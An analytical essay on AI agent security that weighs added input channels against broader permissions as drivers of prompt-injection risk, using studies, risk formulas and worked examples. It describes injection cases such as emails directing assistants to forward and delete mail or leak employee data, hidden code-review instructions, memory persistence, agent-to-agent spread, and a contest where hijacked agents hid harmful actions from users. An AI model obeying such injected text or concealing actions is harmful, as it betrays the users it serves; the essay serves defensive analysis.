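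Each task used one of the five parts, so this increase came from better access, not more channels. It still matters for the case about inputs because attackers can choose where to attack. A single new channel whose instructions the model follows too readily may add more risk than ten whose instructions it rarely follows, even if the total number of attacks stays the same, because attackers can move to it. But falsifying a tool's results is usually harder than posting a product description, so the channels with the highest success rates may not receive the most attacks.

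### Channels and the attacks that arrive through them

In the formula, n stands for exposure, not the number of channels, because a single public address can attract thousands of attacks while a hundred websites may carry no hostile text.

Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts to attack it. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, that record would have been almost impossible. As a rule of thumb, when n independent attempts all fail, one can be 95 percent confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 3 ÷ n, which here is 0.05 percent. But this estimate is based only on the people who happened to try. Willison warned that the failed attempts were no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker, and he would still not use such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

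How much a new channel adds to exposure depends partly on how hard it is for an attacker to use. Anyone can send an email or publish a page, but to control tool descriptions, an attacker must compromise a server or persuade someone to install one the attacker controls. Attackers also leave many openings unused, as the Symantec data on ordinary software showed.

### How the attack surface might grow

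If each tool added one channel, the attack surface would grow linearly with the number of tools. Some researchers suggest that the risk grows faster because tools interact. Maloyan and Namiot tested this with agents connected to between one and five MCP servers, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

Pynt (2025), a security software company, estimated a steeper rise in the risk of exploitation, from 9 percent with one server to over 70 percent with five. The table compares both sets of figures with the formula's results if each server carried an independent 9 percent risk.

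| Servers connected | Attack success in tests (Maloyan and Namiot) | Pynt's risk estimate | Independent 9% risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 36% | 17% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 52% | 25% |
| 5 | 78.3% | over 70% | 38% |
| 10 | not tested | 92% | 61% |

The first set of results comes from actual attacks in which the attacker controlled only one server. The added servers were harmless, so they gave him no new way in, but they let him do more once he was in, because text from the hostile server could cause the agent to use the other servers' tools. With five servers, 72.4 percent of attacks spread to another server's operations. When Maloyan and Namiot blocked all information flow between servers, the success rate of such attacks fell from 61.3 to 8.7 percent, though the agents also completed far fewer of their tasks. The added risk therefore depends on how the tools are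 connected as well as how many there are.

Pynt's figures rise faster than independent risks would. In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef explains that the danger comes more from combining servers than from any one server. He labels the same percentages "high-risk," so they are better read as the share of combinations that Pynt considers dangerous than as the chance that an attack succeeds. Pynt also found that 72 percent of servers offered at least one sensitive capability, such as access to files. An estimate based on such combinations includes what the agent can do as well as what it can read.

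*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 370 of 1,360 MCP servers, or 27.2 percent, had at least one tool that could play a part in an attack. A developer who picked five servers at random from that collection would have about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one with such a tool. The compounding formula works well here because random picks from a large collection are nearly independent. But the count doesn't measure input channels alone, since some of the tools give access to private data, and an attack requires much more than a usable tool.

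The claim that risk grows with longer runs rests on argument. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* ranks systems by how freely the model chooses its next step. At the lower levels, a developer can list every route that data might take and keep untrusted text away from sensitive tools. At the highest level, where the model can call tools in a loop, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences of tool calls.

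In any one run, the agent follows a single sequence and reads at most ten tool results, so its exposure grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. Growth could be somewhat faster, because a hostile result stays in the model's input and may influence each later step. Ten steps contain 45 pairings of a result with a later step, but these 45 chances for influence are far from independent.

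The exponential growth in routes is a problem mainly for the defender, who can no longer check them all in advance. NVIDIA's framework likewise treats greater autonomy as a loss of predictability, not as an increase in risk in itself, and places most of the risk in the tools that can take sensitive actions.

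## The case that consequences drive the risk

The opposing view is that severity matters most. Its proponents argue that language models have always been easy to trick, and that the important change is how much a tricked model can do.

Willison made this argument early, in *Prompt injection* (2023). He gave a GPT-3 translation program a sentence containing an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the program followed it. This did little harm, because only the person who sent the text would see the reply. He then considered a prototype assistant that could search its owner's email and send replies. A stranger could email it an instruction to forward the three most interesting recent messages and delete them. He wrote that with tools like these, prompt injection turns "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability."

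His two examples also differ in who can reach the model, since the translator reads only its user's text and the assistant reads email from strangers. But the argument still holds if the translator reads strangers' email too. An email that hijacked the translator could spoil a translation, while the same email sent to the assistant could expose its owner's correspondence.

Security agencies have since taken similar positions. In December 2025, David C advised developers to concentrate on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, instead of only trying to keep hostile text away from the model. He praised a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC)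 and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce." They also warn that every added component widens the attack surface, so they don't attribute the risk to privileges alone.

AI Now, a research institute, comes closer to making this case. Its researchers asked coding agents to check an untrusted software project for security problems, and text hidden in the project made the agents run an attacker's code. AI Now assumes that an attacker can probably compromise any agent in use. It therefore advises against letting an agent read untrusted data if the agent can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if its output feeds important decisions or unprotected software.

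### How far a set of permissions reaches

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority amplification" for what happens when a model gains tools. The agent acts with its user's privileges, so a small error in deciding whose instructions to follow, which would produce only bad text without tools, can lead it to move money or delete files.

How much an agent can reach depends on its credentials, some of which are easy to overlook. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to count access keys, permissions granted through other services, and sessions left logged in as part of the blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) ends the radius where the system requires a new authorization decision. A software-enforced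 approval step therefore limits the radius, but a warning in the agent's prompt does not.

A permission graph makes this measurable. Each agent, credential and resource is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if whoever controls the first can use the second. In a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues, in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, describe methods that measure an action's scope by the resources accessible in such a graph. For an agent a, the blast radius is

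B(a) = {every resource r that a path of arrows connects to a}.

Suppose an agent at a small software company can reach three resources. Its mail login gives it access to an inbox and a contact list, and a token lets it read the company's code. The owner is considering giving it one more login, either to the newsletter service, which gives access to nothing else, or to the build server, which turns the code into a working product. The build server stores a cloud key that opens the customer database, its backups, the file store and the website, and a payment key that opens the payments account.

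| Agent's added access | Resources it can newly reach | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 |
| Newsletter login | Newsletter service | 4 |
| Build-server login | Build server, customer database, backups, file store, website, payments account | 9 |
| Build-server login, after the owner moves the cloud key elsewhere | Build server, payments account | 5 |

Each login adds one credential, but one gives the agent access to a single new resource while the other triples its blast radius. The blast radius grows by the number of resources that the new credential leads to and the agent could not already reach. An owner who counts only the agent's own credentials will miss most of this increase, because the agent reaches most of the new resources through the build server.

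A hijacked agent might get the stored keys without the login. If its token let it change the code as well as read it, and the build server ran whatever code it received, the agent could add a few lines that copy the keys. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns of such indirect paths, for example through services that issue credentials to other programs.

### Actions that nobody can reverse or stop in time

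The number of reachable resources says little about what an attacker can do to each one. Shi and colleagues score the risk of an action as

R = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope),

where the three terms measure how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects spread. They leave likelihood out of this score on purpose. Suppose a bank transfer scores 0.2 for confidentiality, 0.9 for irreversibility and 0.1 for scope. Its risk is 0.9, whereas an average would give 0.4 and hide the fact that the money is gone. Taking the maximum has a cost of its own, since an action that scored 0.9 on all three would rank no higher than the transfer.

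Autonomy makes reversal harder because an agent can act many times before anyone notices. If each action does about the same harm,

loss = actions per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent × loss per action.

An agent that issues a fraudulent $50 refund every two seconds pays out $15,000 in ten minutes, while a deceived clerk who takes five minutes per refund pays out $100.

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. They also describe a case in which an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs record each action under the agent's trusted identity, so nothing looks wrong and detection takes longer. Requiring a person's approval would help, but AI Now cautions that people who face too many approval requests under time pressure stop reviewing them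 properly.

An agent's speed can do damage even without an attacker. Shi and colleagues discuss the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent reportedly got many users' accounts on services such as WeChat and Alipay frozen in December 2025. The agent had tapped the screen faster than a person could to get flash-sale items and tickets for its users, and the services' fraud controls mistook the users for bots.

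### Compromises that last and spread

Memory lets a planted instruction return in later sessions until someone removes it. If each session has a one-in-ten chance of leading to the instruction's discovery, a single successful attack lasts about ten sessions on average. Some planted records may be much harder to notice. Xu and colleagues cite research in which attackers poisoned an agent's records of apparently successful past work, and the agent's behavior drifted as it imitated those records.

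Spread to other agents multiplies the harm in a similar way. Companies often run an agent with the full access of the employee who created it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describes how an agent created by someone with high clearance can pass access to an agent with lower clearance. This adds an arrow between the agents in the permission graph, and a hijacked agent's blast radius then includes everything the other agent can reach on its behalf. Some of these arrows lead outside the company, and practitioners quoted in the same paper worry about outside agents connected to further parties without authorization.

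Suppose each hijacked agent goes on to hijack r others on average, and r is less than 1. One successful attack then compromises

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

agents on average. That is two agents if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the attack can continue until it runs out of agents to infect. A modest increase in the number of connections can therefore turn a contained incident into a very large one.

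Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection is now only the first step in longer attacks that resemble malware. Their model has seven stages: getting text to the model, overcoming its refusals, exploring what it can reach, persisting in memory, keeping contact with the attacker, spreading, and carrying out the attacker's goal. In 36 prominent studies and incidents spanning about three years, they found a progression from attacks with three of these stages to attacks with five. At least 21 of the attacks had four or more stages according to the paper's abstract, or at least 15 according to its introduction. Either count shows that longer attacks are possible, but not how common they are, because the sample consists of prominent cases, some of them researchers' demonstrations.

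### Why severity can grow in jumps

In the permission graph, severity jumped because one credential led to many resources. It can also jump when two permissions let an attacker do more damage together than separately. Suppose that deleting a company's customer database would cost $5,000 in lost work, because staff could restore it from backups. Deleting only the backups would cost $1,000. Deleting both might cost $500,000, because the records would be gone for good. An agent that can already delete the database therefore becomes far more dangerous if it can also delete the backups.

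An attacker can steal private files through an agent only if the agent can both read the files and send messages. Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline for developers, limits how many risky properties like these an agent may have at once.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the general problem "semantic privilege escalation." An agent has permission to make each tool call in a series, but the calls' combined effect goes beyond what its owner meant to authorize. Software that checks each call separately will approve them all. A developer who adds tools one at a time and considers only whether each new tool is safe can also miss the combined effect.

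### When a few losses dominate the average

If severity grows in jumps, most successful attacks may cost very little while a few cost far more. Suppose that out of 1,000 successful attacks on a company's agents, 990 cost $100 each, nine cost $10,000 each, and one costs $5 million. The total is $5,189,000, or $5,189 per attack. The worst attack accounts for 96 percent of the total, and without it the average would be $189.

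Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to have this effect. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m ÷ x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. For α above 1, the costliest fraction q of losses makes up q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected total. If α is 3, the costliest 1 percent of attacks cause about 5 percent of the losses. If α is 1.2, they cause about 46 percent.

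These numbers are only illustrations, but we can expect agents' losses to follow such a pattern because of the mechanisms already described: credentials that give access to many others, combinations of powers, and attacks that spread. An attacker cannot take more than the agents involved can reach, so a pure Pareto curve overstates the far end of the tail.

When losses from attacks are heavy-tailed, a company's past experience is a poor guide to its risk. If one successful attack in 1,000 is ruinous, a company that has suffered 100 successful attacks has about a 90 percent chance of never having seen a ruinous one. Judging from its records, it would conclude that hijacked agents are only a nuisance.

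A heavy tail also makes limits on permissions unusually valuable. Suppose the company restricts its agents so that no attack can cost more than $10,000. The average loss in the example falls from $5,189 to $199, although every attack still succeeds. Improving the model's resistance would reduce expected losses as much only if it stopped about 25 of every 26 attacks that now succeed. This is the best argument for concentrating on consequences, but it depends on the tail, because the same restriction would save nothing if every attack cost $100.

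### If attacks rarely succeed

Severity matters only if attacks succeed, and the usual argument is that some probably always will. David C doubts that anyone will find a complete fix, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Willison similarly argued that if a filter stops 95 percent of attacks, attackers will look for the other 5 percent and share what they find. Schneier and his coauthors therefore propose a defense that "assumes initial access will occur" and tries to block the later stages (quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *promptware kill chain*, 2026).

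This reply shows that the success rate is above zero, but expected loss depends on how high that rate is. Suppose new permissions multiply the average loss per successful attack by 26, while a better model cuts the success rate by a factor of 50, from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. Expected loss then falls by almost half. Severity drives the risk only if it grows faster than the success rate falls.

A better reply is that limits on an agent's permissions are more dependable than its resistance to attack, which testers can measure only against the attacks they try. If an agent has no credential for the payments account, it makes no difference how cleverly an attacker words an email.

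Shi and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt something outside its permissions. They imagine an agent that simulates another program and tries to delete the system's root directory only if that program eventually stops. A procedure that worked for every agent could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular agent. It arguably supports fixed permissions, though Shi and colleagues present it as a failure of them. An operating system that denies permission to delete the directory will block the attempt whether or not anyone predicted it.

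Limiting an agent's permissions also reduces the harm from ordinary mistakes that involve no attacker. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

### Who decides how much an agent can reach

Another objection is that severity need not rise as models improve, because whoever deploys an agent sets its permissions. If a company switches to a more capable model but leaves the agent's credentials unchanged, an attack can do no more damage than before. On this account, severity results from careless administration, which companies can fix without waiting for better models.

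Defenders of the view reply that companies predictably grant agents too much access. According to ASD's ACSC and its partners, organizations often set permissions too broadly during design, such as by letting a calendar bot see everyone's meetings instead of only the requester's. In their purchasing example, the company grants broad access to reduce friction and never reviews it after launch.

Owners also have a practical reason to grant agents more access. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a year of agent deployments inside one organization, where broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences, but overly narrow permissions left agents making decisions from incomplete information. As models become able to handle longer tasks, owners gain more from giving them the access those tasks require. Severity may then rise with capability indirectly, because people choose to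 delegate more.

A more capable model might also make fuller use of the permissions it already has. In the software company's graph, getting from the build server to the customer database takes several steps, and a weak model might fail at one of them. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the blast radius hijacked models reach in practice.

The objection still has force, because owners can often give an agent the access a task needs without every power that usually comes with it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests letting an agent read all the evidence it needs to propose a change, while a separate identity with narrower permissions carries out the change after approval. In the example of the database and its backups, this would prevent a hijacked agent from deleting either on its own. It would not stop the agent from leaking customer records it can read, unless the owner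 also restricted where it can send data.

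## The case that the two effects cannot be treated separately

A third view is that inputs and consequences jointly determine an agent's risk. One tool can bring in hostile text and also give an attacker a harmful action to trigger with it. Most attacks need both, and attackers prefer valuable targets. If so, the risk can't be divided into a share from inputs and a share from consequences, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its width and a share from its height.

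### Tools that work in both directions

Web access is the clearest example. An owner who gives her email assistant web search so that it can read more also gives it a way to leak her mail through the web addresses it requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log those addresses, so an attacker can read the leaked text in his own site's logs.

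*Parasites in the Toolchain* confirmed that, of 12,230 tools offered by MCP servers, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only six could both bring in outside text and send data out. That may be an undercount, since any tool that fetches an address the model chooses can leak a little data through the address. Still, most tools do one job, so the case depends more on what tools can do together.

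### Sources paired with actions

Security engineers often trace data through a program from a source, where an outsider can influence it, to a sink, where it can do damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this to agents and concludes that an attacker needs both. Its example is an email about a company restructuring that outside researchers used to attack ChatGPT in 2025. The email told the recipient's assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to an outside "compliance validation system." The inbox was the source and the submission was the sink. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about new employees.

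An attacker can often swap one source for another. The security company Snyk described an attack on the code editor Cursor that started from a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, and noted that a public proposal to change some code could have served instead. Sinks vary just as much. Teaching slides from UT Austin list the command line, files, the network and cloud services. If any source can work with any dangerous action, an agent with m sources and k such actions has

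pairs = m × k.

Suppose an agent has one source and one dangerous action, and its developer adds four sources and three actions. The number of pairs goes from 1 to 5 × 4 = 20. Four of the 19 new pairs join a new source to the old action, and three join the old source to a new action. The remaining 12 join a new source to a new action, and they would not exist if the developer had made only one of the two additions. In general, adding a sources and b actions creates

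(a × k) + (b × m) + (a × b)

new pairs, and there is no obviously right way to divide the last term between sources and actions. It matters little when a developer adds one tool to an agent that already has dozens, but it can outweigh everything else when a simple assistant becomes a general one in a single upgrade.

An attacker who wants to steal data also needs the agent to have access to private data. Willison calls this three-part combination the lethal trifecta. With three parts, the tools in the MCP census could form 487 × 406 × 190 chains, or about 37.6 million.

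That is an upper limit, because many of these chains would not work. The researchers built ten, nine of them by combining popular tools from different servers at random, and tried each one ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that always failed had to scrape a web page, look up work plans, and publish them as the name of a folder in a music collection. *Parasites in the Toolchain* attributes the failure to the three tools being so unrelated.

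*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often skills, which are add-ons made of instructions and scripts that users install in an agent, are dangerous together but not alone. An automatic scanner passed 651 skills individually, which form 211,575 pairs. It flagged 22 percent of the pairs for having a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. People then checked a sample of the flagged combinations and judged about 18 percent to be real risks. Wang and colleagues project from this that roughly 4 percent of all pairs are risky. At that rate, someone who installs five skills at random should expect 0.4 risky pairs out of ten, while someone who installs 20 should expect nearly eight out of 190.

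Many existing frameworks largely omit checks on sequences of tool calls, according to *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026).

Combining tools can also change the chance that an attack succeeds. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, write the risk of a sequence of skills as

r = a × q,

where a is now the chance that the agent follows the sequence and q is the chance that the sequence then ends in harm. In one group of tests, a harmless-looking security skill vouched for a risky step that came later. Xie and colleagues argue that such an endorsement can raise both numbers, because the agent becomes more likely to continue and less careful when it does. On four of the five models they tested, more than 96.5 percent of these attacks succeeded. A skill that only gives opinions need not open a route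 for outsiders or hold any dangerous permission, so neither of the two claims about added capability accounts for its effect.

### Attackers who choose their targets

The number of attacks an agent receives depends partly on what an attacker could gain from it. OpenAI writes that its browser agent becomes "a higher-value target" as it helps users do more. In the invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed in October 2026, the attackers sent their emails mostly to financial controllers, who can move money.

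A simple model shows how this works. An attacker who cares only about money will attack if

p × G > c,

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of trying. Suppose an attack on the email assistant works 1 percent of the time and gains the attacker $1,000. His expected gain is $10, so he won't bother if the attack takes $30 worth of effort. The owner then lets the assistant pay invoices, which raises the prize to $20,000. Even if she also installs a better model that halves his chance of success, his expected gain is now $100, and he attacks. She has added no input channel, but her exposure has gone up because the stakes have. If she capped payments at $5,000, his expected gain would fall to $25 and he would leave her alone.

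Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, calculate the most damage an attacker can do on a given budget. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps. In their example, an attacker can stop a factory's production with a cyberattack, which costs 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Alternatively, he can force a door, which costs 2 units and does $10,000 of damage, and plant a bomb, which costs 3 units and does no damage unless he has forced the door. The two steps together do $310,000 of damage. How much damage the bomb adds therefore depends on whether the attacker can get in, and how likely he is to use it depends on his budget.

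A target's value matters less to attackers when each attack takes little effort. Someone who sends the same email to a million addresses has little reason to choose among them, so an assistant with nothing worth stealing will get the email too. Severity should therefore raise exposure most for attacks that take some effort per victim.

### Cox's criticism of the product formula

Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes "Risk = Threat x Vulnerability x Consequence" as a widely used approach. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. These are close to the three factors in the equation for agents.

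Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations among its factors and that the risks it gives for separate targets do not add up properly. He also argued that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that the resulting scores cannot show a defender how best to spend a budget. His most basic complaint was that analysts who assign a probability to an attacker's actions, without modeling how the attacker adapts, may get the wrong answer. He preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and chooses a defense accordingly.

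Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give a worked example. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. The standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends defending against B alone, which saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. If it wouldn't, he switches to A. Splitting the defense then saves

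(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

lives, which makes it the better choice.

In another of their examples, records of past attacks show that type B succeeded more often than type A for both skilled attackers (91 percent against 50) and unskilled ones (10 percent against 5). Yet A's overall success rate was 46 percent and B's only 11, because the skilled attackers had mostly used A. Someone who saw only the overall rates would wrongly take A for the weak point. An agent's owner could make the same mistake when comparing how often hostile emails and hostile web pages fool it.

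Barry Ezell, a defender of the formula, complained that such toy examples did not prove that the critics' own methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, but it doesn't show how often the formula misleads people in practice. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found the formula well suited to floods and earthquakes but inadequate for calculating terrorism risk. It still recommended keeping threat, vulnerability and consequence as a framework for thinking about risk. Analysts could in principle estimate each factor conditional on the others and still multiply them, but feedback, where a choice that affects one factor changes another,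 is harder to represent.

As a record of past losses, the equation for agents is true by definition, so Cox's criticism does not apply to it. The criticism does apply when someone estimates the factors separately and multiplies them to forecast losses.

His complaint about subjective numbers is weaker here because terrorist attacks are rare, whereas a company can count the hostile emails it catches and run thousands of test attacks on its own agent. His point about adding risks still applies when an email and a web page could each lead an agent to give away the same password, since adding the two risks may count one loss twice.

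The point about adaptation applies to agents at least as well as to terrorism, because an attacker can often practice on his own copy of the product. Suppose he writes 200 versions of an attack, and exactly one works. If he sends them all, the victim receives 200 hostile inputs with a success rate of 0.5 percent. If he tests them on his own copy first and sends only the one that works, the victim receives one hostile input with a success rate of 100 percent. Multiplying the number of hostile inputs by the success rate gives one success in both cases. But in the second case the model looks defenseless and the exposure looks trivial, although the model and the kinds of input it accepts are the same.

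### Changing one factor at a time

People who want to keep the two effects apart can accept nearly all of this argument, because the effect of adding a source or an action can still be calculated while the other is held fixed. If an agent has ten sources and two dangerous actions, adding another source creates two new source-action pairs, and adding another dangerous action creates ten. Both numbers depend on what the agent already has, but each measures the effect of a single change.

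The same goes for tools that both take in information and send it out. OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard checks whether an agent would pass something it learned in the conversation to a third party. If so, it asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. This restricts what the tool can send out, but the agent can still read the web.

Wang and colleagues kept a harmful request the same and changed only which skills the agent had. The model complied most often when no skills were installed, in 17 of 18 trials. They concluded that the skills determine what an agent can reach, while the model determines whether it uses that reach. Because the researchers made the request openly, the result concerns the model's willingness to obey its user, not its resistance to injected text. The same design would also work for testing that resistance.

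Attackers' choices are harder to hold fixed. In a laboratory, a researcher can measure the direct effect of letting an agent make payments by sending it the same 100 attacks before and after the change. Outside the laboratory, the ability to make payments may also attract more attacks. An owner deciding whether to allow payments needs to know the total effect, including that of any extra attacks.

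### The email assistant in numbers

Suppose the email assistant's owner adds web search, memory and the ability to pay invoices, and switches to a better model at the same time. Invented figures for this case show what separating the two effects can and cannot do.

| | Before | After | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs per year | 10 | 50 | 5 | +41% |
| Chance that each succeeds | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | −18% |
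| Loss per success | $1,000 | $20,000 | 20 | +77% |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 | $5,000 | 50 | 100% |

It would be natural to change one factor at a time and see how many dollars each adds, but the answer depends on the order. If the hostile inputs increase first, they add $400, taking the expected loss from $100 to $500. If they increase last, they add $4,000, taking it from $1,000 to $5,000. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

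ln 50 = ln 5 + ln 0.5 + ln 20.

Each factor's share, shown in the last column of the table, is the natural logarithm of that factor divided by ln 50. The shares are the same whatever order the factors are applied in. On this measure, the larger losses account for 77 percent of the fifty-fold rise and the additional inputs for 41 percent, while the better model offsets 18 percent.

These shares do not measure how much the owner would save by reversing a change. If she took back enough permissions to return the loss per success to $1,000, her expected loss would drop from $5,000 to $250, or by 95 percent. If she instead cut the hostile inputs back to ten, her expected loss would drop to $1,000, or by 80 percent. The two savings add up to more than 100 percent because each change multiplies the effect of the other. The method also fails if a factor starts at zero, as it would for an assistant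 that could do no harm before the upgrade, because zero has no logarithm.

Correlation between an attack's chance of success and the loss it would cause makes more trouble. Suppose the owner estimates the two separately, by averaging each over all 50 hostile inputs. Half of the inputs aim at a loss of $1,000 and half at a loss of $39,000, so the average is $20,000. Half have a 0.1 percent chance of success and half have a 0.9 percent chance, so the average is 0.5 percent. Multiplying these averages by the 50 inputs gives her an estimate of $5,000 a year, but the true figure depends on which attacks are more likely to succeed.

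| Which attacks succeed more often | Expected yearly loss | Loss per success | Share from inputs | Share from success rate | Share from loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | $5,000 | $20,000 | +41% | −18% | +77% |
| The cheap ones | $1,200 | $4,800 | +65% | −28% | +63% |
| The costly ones | $8,800 | $35,200 | +36% | −15% | +80% |

The averages she measured are the same in all three rows. If the more damaging attacks usually fail, as they might if models refuse openly harmful actions more often, the added inputs contribute slightly more than the larger losses. If those attacks usually work, the larger losses contribute more than twice as much as the added inputs. She can correct this error by counting only the losses from attacks that succeed, or by doing the calculation separately for each kind of attack, as the National Research Council's remark about conditional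 estimates implies.

Better averages won't help if one factor changes another. Suppose that web search and memory only doubled the number of hostile inputs, and that the power to pay multiplied it by another 2.5 because it attracted thieves. The table counts the whole five-fold increase under inputs. If the owner instead attributes each increase to the change that caused it, web search and memory account for 18 percent of the rise, the better model cancels out that 18 percent, and the power to pay accounts for 100 percent. She cannot tell from her records which attribution is right, because she made all the changes at once. She would need to compare assistants that read the same material but differ in whether they can pay.

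## Whether more capable models resist enough attacks to offset added inputs

Added inputs and permissions matter only to the extent that attacks succeed. People at AI companies therefore commonly think that the success rate is the deciding factor, and that developers can keep lowering it through training.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, are the most favorable example for the view that more capable models resist enough attacks to offset their added inputs. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet." He added that the attack success rate drops to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with software that looks for injections and with Auto Mode, a feature of its coding agent. The Decoder reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser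 scenarios. However, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

How far the labs' view holds depends on whether more capable models resist attacks better and whether that resistance holds up against stronger attackers and new kinds of input.

### A contest between people and 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email, and the contestant wrote one piece of content for the agent to read next. To succeed, the contestant usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final message to the user.

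Contestants succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues found that models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, tended to have lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.31). Scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in rates between models. Even this relationship may be due to chance, since with 13 models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about three times in ten if scores and rates were unrelated.

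Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85 percent on the science questions, yet attacks worked 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi. The link between capability and resistance was clearer among one company's models. Attacks worked 1.3 percent of the time on the small Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent on the more capable Sonnet 4.5, and less often still on Opus 4.5, which is more capable than Sonnet. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability. This supports half of the labs' view, since training can apparently lower the rate, but a company can also build a very capable model that is easy to hijack.

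For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and about 60 worked. Those successes came from only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, but the model's success curve did not flatten, which it would have done if contestants had used up a small stock of weaknesses. Some attempts may still have had a better chance than others, because contestants could switch to easier scenarios or reuse ideas that had worked on other models. Several models' curves steepened between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found an approach that worked widely.

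Attackers in the contest could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A stranger emailing someone's assistant would have to guess most of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks work.

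In other ways, the contest made it harder for attackers to succeed. An attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it. Without the concealment requirement, the success rate was about 16 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly twice the published figure, and between 1 and 3 percent for Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Contestants also could not follow up after the agent responded. The rates are an upper bound only for attackers about as skilled as the contestants.

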